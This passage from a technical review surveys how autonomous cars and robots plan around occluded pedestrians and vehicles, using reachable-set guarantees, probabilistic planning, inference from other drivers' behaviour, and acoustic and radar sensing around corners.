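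A path is safe if the two sets do not overlap at any moment along it. The car may therefore drive towards places where somebody could be hidden, as long as it would see them in time to get out of the way.

Zhang and Fisac's planner maximizes how far the vehicle gets by the end of a long plan and predicts how the vehicle's view will change on the way. The vehicle therefore moves to see around an obstacle when doing so will let it get further, even though the planner has no separate reward for seeing more. Wang, Fernandez Lopez and Stiller (2020), in *Generating Efficient Behaviour with Predictive Visibility Risk for Scenarios with Occlusions*, more directly count the predicted risk from hidden areas against each path. This is easier to add to an existing planner, but somebody has to decide how to weigh that risk against lost time.

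Zhang and Fisac tested their planner in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, against one that avoided the whole reachable set:

- At a T-junction where parked trucks hid some of the traffic, the comparison planner always froze. The game planner slowed down, saw that an approaching vehicle was too far away to reach it, and accelerated through. In another run the vehicle appeared earlier, so the car stopped and let it pass.
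- Behind a truck travelling at 12 m/s, the comparison planner never tried to overtake. The game planner dropped back for a better view, moved out and got past. When an oncoming car appeared earlier, it gave up and returned to its lane.
- On the approach to a blind hilltop, the game planner drove faster than the comparison planner while remaining able to stop for a stationary obstacle beyond it.

These were a few hand-built scenes in which the simulator gave the planner the exact position of every visible vehicle. They show that the method can remove unnecessary caution, but not how often it would do so in ordinary traffic.

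### What the guarantee covers

The promise common to these planners is narrower than "no collisions". If the vehicle starts with a safe way out, it will never drive into a place that a hidden road user could have reached within the assumed limits. Several things have to be true for this to hold:

- No hidden road user is faster than the assumed top speed. In the version with memory, vehicles also have to keep to the direction of their lane, so a cyclist riding the wrong way is not covered.
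- Any map the planner uses is correct. The TurtleBot needs none, because it lets people move in any direction. Nyberg and colleagues use a map of the lanes to rule out some movements, and a wrong map could rule out a real one.
- Any space that the sensors report as empty is empty. The planner also has to know how far its sensors reach and treat everything beyond that range as hidden.
- The brakes perform as expected. If a wet road halves the braking to 4 m/s², the passing speed for a 2-metre gap and a walking pedestrian falls from 31 to 15 km/h.

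The guarantee also depends on what counts as safe. Firoozi and colleagues accept a plan in which a pedestrian runs into the robot after it has stopped, because serious injury is then unlikely and the pedestrian is at fault. That is reasonable for a small indoor robot, but a car that stops in the middle of a junction may be hit from the side at speed. Zhang and Fisac call this kind of guarantee weak, and their planner does not count stopping in a junction or an oncoming lane as safe. Their guarantee allows for only one hidden opponent at a time, and the car must avoid the entire reachable set of any others.

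Tests often use road users who stay within the planner's assumptions. In one simulation in *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023), the planner assumed that hidden vehicles drove at no more than 4.44 m/s, and the hidden vehicle drove at 4.2 m/s. The planner let it pass and then continued. A Chalmers master's thesis, *Robust MPC-based Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving under Occlusion*, reports a collision rate of 0%, compared with over 10% for an ordinary planner. The theory predicts no collisions in any test whose road users obey the assumed limits, so a test that included some who exceed them would be more informative.

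The results in *OcclusionCBF* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) suggest that a safety proof can also fail to carry over to a crowded scene. Kim and colleagues built a safety filter that checks each command from a robot's normal controller before the robot carries it out. The filter predicts what would happen if the robot switched to a backup manoeuvre now. It allows the command if the backup would stay clear of every growing reachable set, and otherwise changes the command as little as possible. Kim and colleagues prove that such a filter always has a safe command available and avoids every hidden obstacle that obeys the speed limit.

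They then simulated robots with a top speed of 1 m/s crossing a 30-by-30-metre area full of moving obstacles, with 100 random trials for each setting. With the most obstacles, a robot that steers like a wheeled vehicle finished 86% of its trials, and a robot with limited braking finished 70%. In the other trials, the robot collided or the filter could not find a permissible command. These were still the best results among the tested methods that treated their safety limits as strict.

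The robot can fail despite the proof because the proof assumes that a valid backup manoeuvre remains available whenever a new scan updates the robot's view of its surroundings. This may not hold in a crowd, where obstacles keep creating new blind spots, sometimes right beside the robot. The working version also checks the backup manoeuvre only at sampled moments. The paper does not report how many failures came from each cause.

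The filter needed less than 5 milliseconds per command, while the planner by Firoozi and colleagues took 69 to 187 milliseconds in the same tests. That planner was at a disadvantage because it assumes that objects blocking the view stay still, and in these tests they moved. Kim and colleagues also ran a test with two real robots, one of which came out from behind a wall. With a filter that considered only visible obstacles, the other robot reacted too late and they collided. With the new filter, it steered away from the wall before the hidden robot appeared, and it reached its goal.

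### Excessive caution and deadlock

The usual complaint about these planners is that they are too cautious to be useful. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) raised it early, using examples such as a child hidden behind a parked car. It warns that a planner that makes no assumptions about the hidden road user will produce "over defensive, non natural driving." It therefore treats some speeds as unreasonable for a hidden road user, so a car need not prepare for a vehicle coming out of a side road at one of those speeds.

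The van example shows how easily a cautious planner can get stuck. If the gap is 1 metre and children can run, the car can't pass at any speed. Waiting won't help, because the blind spot stays where it is until the car or the van moves. Gaps this small are common on narrow streets. Outside the school in Santa Monica, the robotaxi's 17 mph would have satisfied the condition only if there had been about 4 metres between its path and the queue. A strict planner would probably have crawled past the queue or refused to pass it. Crawling would have been sensible there, but the planner would do the same at four in the morning, because its calculation doesn't include how likely a child is to be there.

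Most encounters with hidden road users may not require so much caution. Ma and colleagues simulated a car controlled by a simple car-following rule in encounters where a collision was still avoidable after the hidden road user appeared. After weighting the results by how common each kind of encounter was, they found that the car collided in 6.5% of the pedestrian tests and 3.7% of the vehicle tests. But it collided in all 16 pedestrian tests with the shortest time window, half a second. This suggests saving most of the caution for places where somebody could appear at very close range.

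A planner can weight each phantom road user, an imagined pedestrian or vehicle placed in an unseen area, by how likely it is to exist. Where a reachable-set planner treats every phantom as real, a weighted planner multiplies the harm of hitting it by the probability that it is there. A phantom outside a school at drop-off time might then count ten times as much as one on an ordinary street. *From Shadows to Safety* (Moller, Schwarzmeier and Betz, 2025) combines phantoms with context and a memory of which areas have been hidden. Another approach, which Nyberg and colleagues describe in their 2024 survey of earlier work, scatters imagined vehicles along the unseen lanes and simulates them to estimate the chance of a collision. Weighting avoids most of the deadlocks but gives up the safety guarantee, because a planner that underestimates the chance of a child behind a van will drive past too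 fast.

### Planning over probabilities

A more thorough method is to plan with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which models decisions made with incomplete information. The planner keeps a probability for each possible state of the world, such as "child behind the van" and "nobody behind the van", and updates these probabilities as new sensor data arrives. It compares actions by both their effects and the information they would provide.

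In the earlier parked-van example, which used invented figures, the chance of a hidden pedestrian was 4.8%. Carrying on had an expected loss of about 48 units, and slowing down about 10.5. Suppose the car can also move half a metre towards the centre line to look behind the van, which adds 0.5 units of delay. It then drives on if nobody is there, or slows down if somebody is, which adds 1 unit and, we assume, always avoids a collision. The expected loss is 0.5 + 0.048 × 1, or about 0.55 units. Looking first is by far the best option, but a planner that ignored what it might learn would count only the added delay and not the benefit of looking.

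POMDP planning takes a lot of computation because each possible position and speed of each hidden road user is a separate state, and the number of possible futures multiplies with every step. Zhang and Fisac write that POMDP planners drive less cautiously than reachable-set planners but have to simplify the problem to be practical, and offer no safety guarantee. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova add that solvers fast enough to run while driving examine only a sample of the possible futures and so handle rare events poorly. If the chance of a hidden pedestrian is 1 in 1,000 and the solver samples 500 futures at random, there is a 61% chance that none of them contains the pedestrian. The car would then plan as if the street were certainly empty. A solver can sample more of the dangerous futures, but its designers have to know which ones those are.

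A planner that works with probabilities also needs a good model of how pedestrians behave. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) sets up a simulated test with five kinds of pedestrian who come out from behind an obstacle: those who hesitate, turn back, stop in the road, suddenly speed up as the car gets close, or rush out at the last moment. A planner that predicts a steady walk across the road would be wrong about all five, while the reachable set already contains them as long as none exceeds the maximum speed it assumes for pedestrians.

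### Hoping for the best with a way out

Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova try to gain the benefits of optimistic planning while keeping the safety guarantee. Their planner builds a tree of possible futures and chooses its preferred speed by assuming that no hidden road user will appear. Each branch must also keep a braking manoeuvre available that would be safe against every hidden road user in the reachable set. The car can then approach a blind junction normally for as long as it could still stop, and if the junction turns out to be clear, it never has to brake.

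They argue that the main planner must account for this fallback from the start. Otherwise, it will keep choosing speeds that the safety check has to correct, and passengers will feel each correction as a sudden brake. This is a reason to doubt the appeal of a filter like the one by Kim and colleagues, which can be attached to any controller. The filter may keep the vehicle safe, but passengers' comfort will still depend on how often the controller needs correcting.

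The tree planner has been tested only in simulation, chooses speed but not steering, and assumes perfect detection of everything in view. It also can't get past the van with the 1-metre gap, because a running child could reach the car's path before the car could stop. Better memory would help little, since a child could have walked up behind the van from the pavement at any time. To get through, the planner must assume that children don't run or accept a small chance of hitting one.

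## Reading hidden hazards from other people's behaviour

A reachable-set planner treats a parked van the same way whether the car ahead has just driven past it or stopped beside it. This ignores useful information, because the driver ahead may be able to see behind the van. Since 2017, several research groups have tried to infer what such a driver sees from how their car moves, using the driver as an extra sensor for the ego vehicle.

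### Turning a driver into a sensor

*People as Sensors* (Afolabi, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, 2017) gave the idea its name. In the paper's scenario, a car in the next lane approaches a pedestrian crossing and blocks the ego vehicle's view of anyone stepping out. The ego vehicle can still measure how that car moves.

The researchers first needed to know how drivers react to pedestrians. Five people each drove for about an hour in a simulator, approaching a crossing at 10 to 15 mph. In half the runs, a pedestrian came out from behind a bus stop and then walked boldly across, waited for the car to slow, or stayed at the roadside. This gave 1,440 encounters lasting 5 to 10 seconds each. Three steps turned the recordings into a sensor:

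1. A clustering algorithm sorted half-second stretches of driving into ten typical actions, based on speed, acceleration and distance to the crossing.
2. The researchers divided the space in front of the driver into an occupancy grid, a map made of cells that each hold a probability that something is there. For every cell, they counted how often each action occurred when the cell was occupied and when it was empty.
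3. When the ego vehicle sees the other driver perform one of the ten actions, it uses these counts to update the probability in each hidden cell by Bayes' rule.

The team scored the grids by how far their occupied and free cells lay from those in the true map, with 0 as a perfect match. The new grids averaged 0.169, compared with 1.085 for a standard grid with no inference about hidden space. By the end of the encounters the scores were much closer, at 0.289 and 0.377, presumably because the ego vehicle could then see more of the crossing directly.

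The task was easier in the simulator than on the road because the drivers were told to hold a steady speed, so a pedestrian was almost the only reason to brake. Afolabi and colleagues also tried the idea on JAAD, a set of 346 video clips of real encounters between drivers and pedestrians, with labels for what the driver was doing. In this test, the model was given that there was a hidden pedestrian and had to estimate where. A uniform guess assigned a probability of 0.064 to the true position.

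| What the driver was doing | Probability at the true position | Relative to a uniform guess |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 0.257 | 4 times |
| Slowing down | 0.080 | 1.25 times |
| Speeding up | 0.067 | 1.05 times |
| Moving slowly at a steady speed | 0.027 | 0.4 times |
| Moving fast at a steady speed | 0.002 | 0.03 times |

A stopped car was informative, but when the car was only slowing, which gives earlier warning, the model did only slightly better than guessing. When the driver held a steady speed, it did worse than guessing. Afolabi and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of such examples and the lack of context, and add that a driver at constant speed reveals little about hidden obstacles.

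### Why the model needs several answers

A driver holding a steady speed could be on an open road or in moving traffic. A single grid has to blend the two cases, so it gives the cells ahead of the driver around a 50% chance of being occupied, which describes neither. A planner would be better off with two complete grids, one showing an empty lane and one showing a line of cars, with a probability for each.

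Itkina and colleagues built a model that produces such a list. It is a conditional variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to sort examples into types and to reconstruct an example from its type. It has three parts:

- The first part works only during training. It receives one second of a driver's movement together with the true grid of the 20-by-30-metre area ahead of the driver, and assigns the pair to one of 100 types.
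- The second part has to predict the type from the movement alone.
- The third part draws the grid that belongs to each type.

On the road, the ego vehicle feeds a driver's last second of movement into the second part and gets a probability for each of the 100 grids. For a driver who was slowing down, the two most likely grids both showed something ahead. For one driver moving at a steady speed, the two most likely grids were almost equally probable, with one showing an open lane with cars on either side and the other showing a lane with traffic ahead.

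### Combining several drivers

At a busy junction, the ego vehicle can watch several drivers at once. Itkina and colleagues combine the grids inferred from these drivers using Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of merging evidence that distinguishes conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence. Suppose one driver's movement gives a hidden cell an 80% chance of being occupied. The method assigns 76% of the belief to "occupied" and 19% to "free", and leaves 5% undecided. If a second driver's movement also gives 80%, the combined probability rises to 92%. With four such drivers, it exceeds 99%.

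That confidence is justified only if each driver has looked for themselves. In one of the paper's examples, four drivers have stopped while a hidden car passes, and the fused map correctly marks the area around that car as occupied. But one of the four is waiting behind two of the others and may have stopped only because they did. The method still counts that driver's behaviour as independent evidence.

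Itkina and colleagues trained and tested the system on overhead recordings of one junction without traffic lights. The test set covered 578 ego vehicles. For comparison, they also ran the same fusion method with the 2017 driver model.

| Hidden cells labelled correctly | 2017 driver model | Itkina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All cells | 68.2% | 72.2% |
| Free cells | 68.0% | 72.2% |
| Occupied cells | 83.4% | 66.0% |

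The newer model is better overall but misses twice as many occupied cells. This barely affects the overall figure because only 1 to 2% of the cells were occupied, as the percentages imply. The older model finds more of them partly because it tends to label hidden space as occupied, which also causes more false alarms. For a planner, though, missing a car is usually worse than a false alarm. When the newer model is scored on the best of its three likeliest combined maps, its result on occupied cells rises to 74.6%, which is still below the older model's.

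The fusion method added little over averaging the drivers' grids. Averaging, which leaves four readings of 80% at 80%, labelled 72.1% of all cells and 69.3% of occupied cells correctly. Itkina and colleagues suggest this is because the hidden cells often lie to a driver's side, away from whatever the driver is reacting to. Another possible reason is that drivers at one junction often react to the same thing, in which case multiplying their evidence makes the map too confident.

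### Robots in crowds

People on foot also slow down and swerve for things that a robot can't see. *Occlusion-Aware Crowd Navigation Using People as Sensors* (Mun, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) uses these movements to steer a robot through a simulated crowd of six. The robot can see only 3 metres, and people block its view of one another.

Their system again starts from grids. One network, used only during training, compresses a complete map of the crowd into a short list of numbers. A second network must produce the same list from just the robot's own view over the past second, so it has to learn what a detour or a sudden slowdown implies about people out of view. The list then goes to a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards for reaching the goal and penalties for collisions and near misses. The second network and the policy are trained together.

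The team tested each version of the robot in 500 runs and counted those in which it reached its goal without a collision.

| What the robot could see | Training to match the full map | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Limited view, current moment | No | 79% |
| Limited view, past second | No | 82% |
| Limited view, past second | Yes | 91% |
| Everyone, past second | No | 87% |
| Everyone, past second | Yes | 97% |

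Among the robots with a limited view of the past second, the extra training cut the collision rate from 18% to 9% and the average journey from 16.4 to 13.9 seconds. However, the robot with the limited view and the extra training also did better than a robot that could see everyone but lacked that training. So part of its advantage probably came from processing the map better, rather than from information about hidden people.

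Overall, the inferred maps matched the true map about as poorly as the robot's raw view did. Mun and colleagues found that the maps emphasized people who might cross the robot's path and gave little weight to those walking away. They also dropped a training objective that made the maps more accurate, because it made navigation worse. This trade-off is sensible for a small robot, but it makes the system hard to check, because an engineer can't tell from a map that looks wrong whether the robot will behave badly.

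The simulated people's behaviour was also ideal evidence of hidden people. They followed a standard collision-avoidance rule under which everyone can see everyone else, so a person the robot could see reliably reacted to a neighbour it could not. They ignored the robot by design, so that it could not rely on them to get out of its way. In a demonstration with a real TurtleBot and a crowd of laboratory members, three people suddenly turned right, and the robot correctly inferred that somebody was hidden on the left and avoided a collision. The paper gives no success rate for the real robot.

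### From hidden places to hidden paths

A grid shows where somebody might be now, but planning also requires predicting where that person could be in three seconds. *Planning with Occluded Traffic Agents using Bi-Level Variational Occlusion Models* (Christianos, Karkus and colleagues, 2022) added this step. The system, BiVO, first builds a fused grid much as Itkina and colleagues do. A second network then takes the grid and a picture of the road layout and generates up to 1,000 paths that road users might take out of the hidden areas. The planner adds the expected penalty for colliding with these hypothetical road users to its other penalties, such as those for leaving the lane or accelerating hard, and picks the path with the lowest total penalty.

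Christianos and colleagues tested the plans on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. They computed which recorded road users would have been out of the ego vehicle's sight and removed them from the planner's input. In 98% of scenes, a reference planner that knew the hidden road users' real paths chose exactly the same path as a planner that ignored hidden road users. They called the remaining scenes critical.

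The table shows the extra cost of each planner's choices, relative to the reference, in an open-loop test. This kind of test compares plans with a recording, so the plans can't change what happens next.

| Planner | All scenes | Critical scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores hidden road users | +0.3% | +8.0% |
| BiVO | +8.9% | +6.0% |
| Places vehicles in the likeliest cells of the grid | +15.6% | +10.2% |

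BiVO helped slightly in critical scenes but noticeably raised the plans' average cost. Christianos and colleagues present this as a trade-off, though it also points to a fault in the predictions. A planner that minimizes expected cost using accurate probabilities should do at least as well on average as one that ignores the risk. BiVO's average cost was higher, so it probably predicted too many hidden road users or placed them in the vehicle's path too often.

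The team also ran a closed-loop test, in which the ego vehicle follows its own plan and the scene changes accordingly. BiVO's cost was 0.85% lower than that of the planner with perfect knowledge. This is weak evidence about BiVO, because the recorded road users kept to their original paths and could drive into an ego vehicle that had left its own. In addition, no planner's cost differed from that of the planner with perfect knowledge by more than 1%.

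The 98% figure may understate the importance of hidden road users. When the researchers calculated what the ego vehicle could see, they counted other road users as obstructions but ignored buildings. The recording car's sensors must also have missed some people and vehicles, so they are missing from the data.

### False alarms and duplicate cars

Itkina and colleagues' method and BiVO both infer a separate grid from each driver and merge the grids afterwards, so neither can learn that a queue of stopped cars is one piece of evidence rather than several. *Scene Informer* (2023) instead feeds the movements of all visible road users and the road layout into one network. The network estimates whether somebody is at each of a set of points spread across the hidden areas, and where they would go next.

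In principle, this deals with the overlap between drivers, but the network raises many false alarms. *Don't double it* (Rothenhäusler, Mazzola and colleagues, 2026) found that, at thresholds that gave good scores on the usual measures, fewer than one in 50 of the points the network marked as occupied really were. Many of the false alarms clustered around a real road user. This happened because training penalized a missed road user 50 times as heavily as a false alarm and gave no credit for being one point off, so the safest answer was to mark a whole patch as occupied.

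Their own model, MatchInformer, pairs each real road user with a single prediction before calculating the penalty, and penalises small position errors only lightly. They scored both models on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. With errors of up to 2 metres allowed, MatchInformer scored between 0.28 and 0.40, depending on how much of the scene was hidden, and *Scene Informer* scored between 0.18 and 0.27.

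That is a clear improvement, but the score is still low. Part of it comes from remembering cars that the ego vehicle saw before they went out of view, which is easier than inferring a car from other people's behaviour. The paper shows two scenes, each with one previously seen car and one that the ego vehicle has never seen. Both models located the previously seen cars, but in one scene both missed the never-seen car entirely. Rothenhäusler and colleagues leave planning with these predictions to future work, so it's unclear whether fewer false alarms would correct the excess caution that BiVO showed.

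### Drivers who react to one another

Game theory can model more explicitly how drivers influence each other. Qiu and Fridovich-Keil (2023), in *Inferring Occluded Agent Behavior in Dynamic Games from Noise Corrupted Observations*, assume that each driver wants to reach a destination, keep away from others and avoid needless acceleration. In their model, the drivers' paths form a Nash equilibrium, which means that no driver could do better by changing only their own path.

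Normally, one calculates drivers' paths from their positions and goals. Qiu and Fridovich-Keil run the calculation backwards. They search for the positions, paths and preferences of all the drivers, including hidden ones, whose equilibrium best matches the movements that the ego vehicle's sensors have recorded. If a visible car slows down before an apparently empty junction, an equilibrium that includes a hidden crossing vehicle fits the car's movement much better than one that doesn't.

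The ego vehicle then plans two branches, one for a junction with hidden vehicles and one for a junction without them. Both branches must use the same steering and speed up to the point where the vehicle expects a clear view, so it chooses a compromise weighted by the probability of each case. After that point, it can follow the branch that matches what it sees.

In a simulated junction, this planner stayed about 4.7 metres from vehicles that had started out hidden, compared with 3.7 metres for one that ignored them until they appeared. In separate tests with four to eight road users, changing the assumed probability that hidden ones existed made no significant difference, but planning for a later clear view did, because it made the road users keep further apart. The caution therefore seems to have come much more from preparing for hidden road users to be either present or absent than from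 estimating the odds correctly.

The simulated road users behaved as the theory requires, but real drivers may not. The game also has a fixed number of players, so someone has to decide how many hidden vehicles to look for. Later work has done more to complement the method than to test these assumptions. *A Player Selection Network for Scalable Game-Theoretic Prediction and Planning* (2025) selects the road users that matter most in a scene, but solving the resulting game still requires the full state of each one. It cites Qiu and Fridovich-Keil for ways to estimate missing states.

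*Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) searches for the legal path of a hidden vehicle that would leave the ego vehicle worst off, even if the ego vehicle responds as well as it can. The path must be consistent with what the ego vehicle has seen so far, but the method does not need to explain the visible drivers' choices. The search gives engineers a specific bad case to examine, but does not estimate how likely that case is.

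### Distracted drivers and other reasons to brake

All these methods assume that the visible driver has seen the hazard and is reacting to it. This assumption matters most when the driver doesn't brake. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an attentive driver brakes 95% of the time when there is a pedestrian and 1% of the time when there isn't. Braking then multiplies the odds of a pedestrian by 95, and not braking divides them by about 20. If one driver in five isn't looking, braking still multiplies the odds by 76, but not braking divides them by only about 4.

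A driver's inattention therefore makes their behaviour much less reliable as a sign that the road is clear, but only slightly less reliable as a sign of a hazard. Itkina and colleagues use both kinds of sign. In one of their examples, a driver who has been waiting to turn left begins to move, so the map shows the area ahead of that driver as clear, which suggests that the ego vehicle's own turn may be safe. If that driver has overlooked an oncoming car, the ego vehicle may make the same mistake. A cautious planner could use other drivers' behaviour only to raise its estimate of a hazard, never to lower it, but it would lose some of the time that the method is meant to save.

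A driver who stops for an unrelated reason can also mislead the ego vehicle into acting boldly. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) includes a scenario in which a car on the main road stops for a long time at a junction. The ego vehicle, waiting on a side road, infers that a hidden vehicle is blocking the car, since that would be the "only rational reason" to stop, and pulls out through the gap. If the driver had instead stopped to read a message, the car might start moving again as the ego vehicle crossed in front of it.

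More context can rule out some of the innocent explanations for a driver's behaviour. Itkina and colleagues propose adding maps and the state of traffic lights to their model. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) combines a driver's motion with visual cues such as turn signals, which would help distinguish a car slowing for a turn from one slowing for a pedestrian. The paper applies the method only to the intentions of visible drivers, not to hidden road users.

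Pedestrians reveal even less about their intentions, since they have no indicators and can turn round at any time. Ranaraja (2024), in *Occlusion aware obstacle prediction using people as sensors*, acknowledges that a sudden turn may reflect a change of mind. His system predicts an obstacle after each sharp turn, then deletes predictions that the robot's lidar contradicts. It gives the remaining predictions less weight over time, but more when several people's movements agree. However, the people in his main simulation moved by reacting to obstacles, so the simulation was a poor test of how well the system handles people who turn for no visible reason.

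### Local driving habits

A driver model learned in one place may be wrong about drivers in another. Where drivers seldom stop for people waiting at a crossing, a car that keeps going is weak evidence that the crossing is empty. Afolabi and colleagues warn that their method depends strongly on the scenes and contexts in its data, and they list complex junctions and jaywalking among the situations it does not yet cover.

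The system by Itkina and colleagues shows signs of this dependence even at a single junction. For a second driver, who held a steady speed, the system rated traffic ahead as more likely than an open lane, possibly because the recordings usually contained traffic at that spot. The training and test vehicles came from the same junction, so the test could not show how much this matters elsewhere.

Some of what such a model learns would be wrong in another country. When a driver stopped to turn left, the model placed the hidden traffic ahead and to the driver's left, where oncoming cars came from at that junction. In Britain or Japan, drivers cross the oncoming lane when they turn right, so the hidden cars would be on the other side. Engineers could fix that by mirroring the training data, but they would need recordings of local drivers to teach the model when those drivers give way.

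## Hearing and sensing around corners

At a blind junction on a quiet night, there may be no other drivers whose behaviour could reveal a hazard. But a car coming up the side street still makes noise, throws light on the road and reflects radar, and some of that sound, light and radar gets round the corner before the car comes into view.

In *Evidence of Absence*, Xu and Sankar (2026) combine sound with camera images. If microphones on the ego vehicle pick up an approaching vehicle but the camera shows none where one should be visible, the mismatch suggests that something is hiding it.

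### Three explanations for a sound

Suppose the microphones pick up engine and tyre noise, and the camera shows an empty street. Xu and Sankar compare three explanations:

- A vehicle is hidden. The camera would then almost certainly show nothing.
- A vehicle is in plain view. The camera would show nothing only if it missed the vehicle, so this explanation depends on the camera's miss rate.
- There is no vehicle, and the sound was wind, machinery or some other noise. The camera is right to show nothing.

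The system multiplies each explanation's prior probability by the probabilities of the sound and the empty image given that explanation. The figures in this table are invented, except for the 4% miss rate, which Xu and Sankar measured for a vehicle straight ahead in a clear image.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of this sound | Chance of an empty image | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden vehicle | 5% | 60% | 100% | 0.0300 |
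| Vehicle in view | 15% | 90% | 4% | 0.0054 |
| No vehicle | 80% | 2% | 100% | 0.0160 |

The probability of a hidden vehicle is its product divided by the sum of all three products, 0.0300 / 0.0514, or 58%. Based on the sound alone, it would be 17%, because the most likely source would be a vehicle in view, which the empty image nearly rules out.

The argument depends on how reliably the camera detects visible vehicles. Xu and Sankar blurred, darkened and added noise to video of visible vehicles and counted how often a detector missed them. The miss rate reached 97% with the heaviest noise. With that figure in the table, the probability of a hidden vehicle falls back to 17%, so the empty image provides almost no information. The ego vehicle still needs to be cautious, because there is now a 74% chance that a vehicle is in plain view and the camera has missed it.

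### Setting a limit on false alarms

The system also needs a rule for when to warn. Xu and Sankar use a Neyman–Pearson test, which fixes the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and then detects as many real hazards as that limit allows. It does this by warning on the observations with the highest likelihood ratios until the false-alarm rate reaches the limit.

| What the microphones pick up | If a vehicle is hidden | If none is | Likelihood ratio |
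|---|---|---|---|
| Strong rumble | 50% | 1% | 50 |
| Faint rumble | 30% | 4% | 7.5 |
| Unclear hum | 15% | 15% | 1 |
| Almost nothing | 5% | 80% | 0.06 |

With a limit of 5%, the system should warn on both kinds of rumble, which detects 80% of hidden vehicles. With a limit of 1%, it can warn only on the strong rumble, which detects 50%. Warning on a third of the unclear hums instead would also reach the 5% limit but detect only 5% of hidden vehicles.

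In practice nobody knows these percentages exactly, so Xu and Sankar chose the lowest threshold that kept false alarms within the limit on one set of hazard-free recordings. They then tested it on others.

This rule is easier to set up than the expected-cost calculation for the parked van because it doesn't require an estimate of how common hidden hazards are or how bad a collision would be. But without those estimates, the threshold is the same outside a school at drop-off time as on an empty road at night.

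### What the recordings showed

Xu and Sankar ran their main test on existing recordings from *Hearing What You Cannot See* (Schulz, Mattar and colleagues, 2020), made at five T-junctions in Delft, in the Netherlands. These were real streets, but the car with the microphones was stationary. Of the 83 test recordings, 42 had a vehicle approaching out of sight and 41 had none. No vehicle braked or steered in response to the warnings, which Xu and Sankar intend as advice to a driver rather than commands to the car.

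| Decision rule | Detected before coming into view | Average warning | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier from Delft | 100% | 2.29 s | 350 |
| The same, if the signal persists | 88% | 1.88 s | 185 |
| Xu and Sankar, 2% limit | 88% | 1.69 s | 107 |
| Xu and Sankar, 5% limit | 93% | 2.15 s | 262 |

At the same detection rate, the new rule cut false alarms by 42%, from 19 to 11, but the recordings without hazards total only about six minutes. Xu and Sankar give a 95% interval of 19 to 214 false alarms per hour for their rule. Even the central estimate is one every 34 seconds, which few drivers would tolerate. The original classifier raised a false alarm about every ten seconds, so some of its early detections may have been luck.

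The improvement came from how the system set its threshold, not from the reasoning from the empty image. The camera never shows a vehicle that is still around the corner, so the check always gave the same result, and removing it changed none of the figures in the table.

The check mattered only in a separate test, in which Xu and Sankar degraded the video of vehicles already in view. Detection by camera alone fell to 3%, while the combined system stayed above 87%. This result is useful, but it mainly shows that microphones can still detect vehicles when the video is poor.

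The system also attaches a probability to each warning. These probabilities closely matched how often a hazard was present, with an average error of 3.4 percentage points. But half of the recordings contained an approaching vehicle. On ordinary streets, where hidden vehicles are presumably rarer, the probabilities would be too high unless someone recalibrated them.

### Working out whether the source is approaching

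A car driving away also makes noise, so it would help to know whether the source is getting closer. At 30 km/h, the Doppler shift, the rise in pitch as a source approaches, is an unreliable clue because it is only 2 to 3%, while braking and gear changes alter the engine's pitch by about 5%. Xu and Sankar could use the Doppler shift in just one of 41 passes.

They had more success with loudness. If sound energy E falls with the square of the distance, then for a vehicle approaching at a steady speed

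rate of change of log E = 2 / time until arrival

A vehicle 20 metres away and approaching at 10 m/s will arrive in two seconds, so the logarithm of its sound energy is rising by 1 per second. A system can estimate the arrival time from this rate without knowing the vehicle's distance or loudness. A wall that blocks a constant share of the sound doesn't change the rate.

Near a corner, the share of sound that is blocked changes as the vehicle moves, and drivers slow down for the junction. The estimated arrival times had almost no correlation with the true ones (0.07). A fast rise in loudness was still a rough sign that a vehicle was close. Adding this sign to the system raised detection from 88% to 90%, or one more approach out of 42, but also added about one false alarm.

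### Echoes from the opposite wall

The recordings come from the first of three older methods for sensing around corners. Schulz and colleagues mounted 56 microphones, costing about a dollar each, on the roof of a Toyota Prius. Sound reaches each microphone at a slightly different moment, and a computer can use these differences to work out how much sound arrives from each direction.

A hidden car's sound is usually loudest from the wrong direction. In one recording, a car approached from the right, but its sound was loudest from about 40 degrees to the left, where it bounced off the opposite wall. Once the car was in view, the sound was loudest from 25 degrees to the right, where the car was.

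Schulz and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier on the whole pattern. They divided one second of sound into two halves and measured the energy from 30 directions in each. The classifier used these 60 numbers to predict whether a vehicle was approaching unseen from the left, approaching unseen from the right, already in view, or absent.

With the Prius stationary, the classifier was right 92% of the time. A method that used only the loudest direction was right 64% of the time, even though it didn't have to recognize recordings with no vehicle. On continuous recordings, the classifier reached the same accuracy as a camera-based detector, but more than a second earlier.

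The false echo also affects Xu and Sankar's method, which looks for a visible vehicle in the direction of the sound. If another car were moving in front of the opposite wall, the system could mistake that car for the source and dismiss the hidden one.

Schulz and colleagues expected a practical system to use only a few microphones spread around the vehicle, and in their data the best set of seven did about as well as all 56. Spreading the microphones out makes it harder to locate each one precisely relative to the other sensors, because the car's body blocks some of the sound. In *Spatio-Temporal Calibration of a Vehicle-Mounted Microphone Array for Autonomous Driving*, Seegert, Taupitz and colleagues (2026) solved this by bursting balloons around a full-size vehicle with eight microphones. About a dozen bursts were enough to calibrate the microphones, which could then track a moving source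 to within a few degrees of the lidar's reading.

### Radar reflected off walls and parked cars

A plastered wall scatters visible light in all directions, so very little light completes the path from a car to the wall, on to a hidden person and back. Car radar has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres. A surface flat on that scale acts like a mirror and reflects much more of the signal in one direction.

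Scheiner, Kraus and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing Around Street Corners*, used this to find hidden pedestrians and cyclists from a test car:

1. The radar picks up a moving object that appears to be behind a wall, as an object in a mirror appears to be behind the glass.
2. A lidar on the same car measures where the wall is.
3. If the straight line from the radar to the apparent object crosses the wall, the software treats the object as a reflection and moves it to the matching position on the near side.
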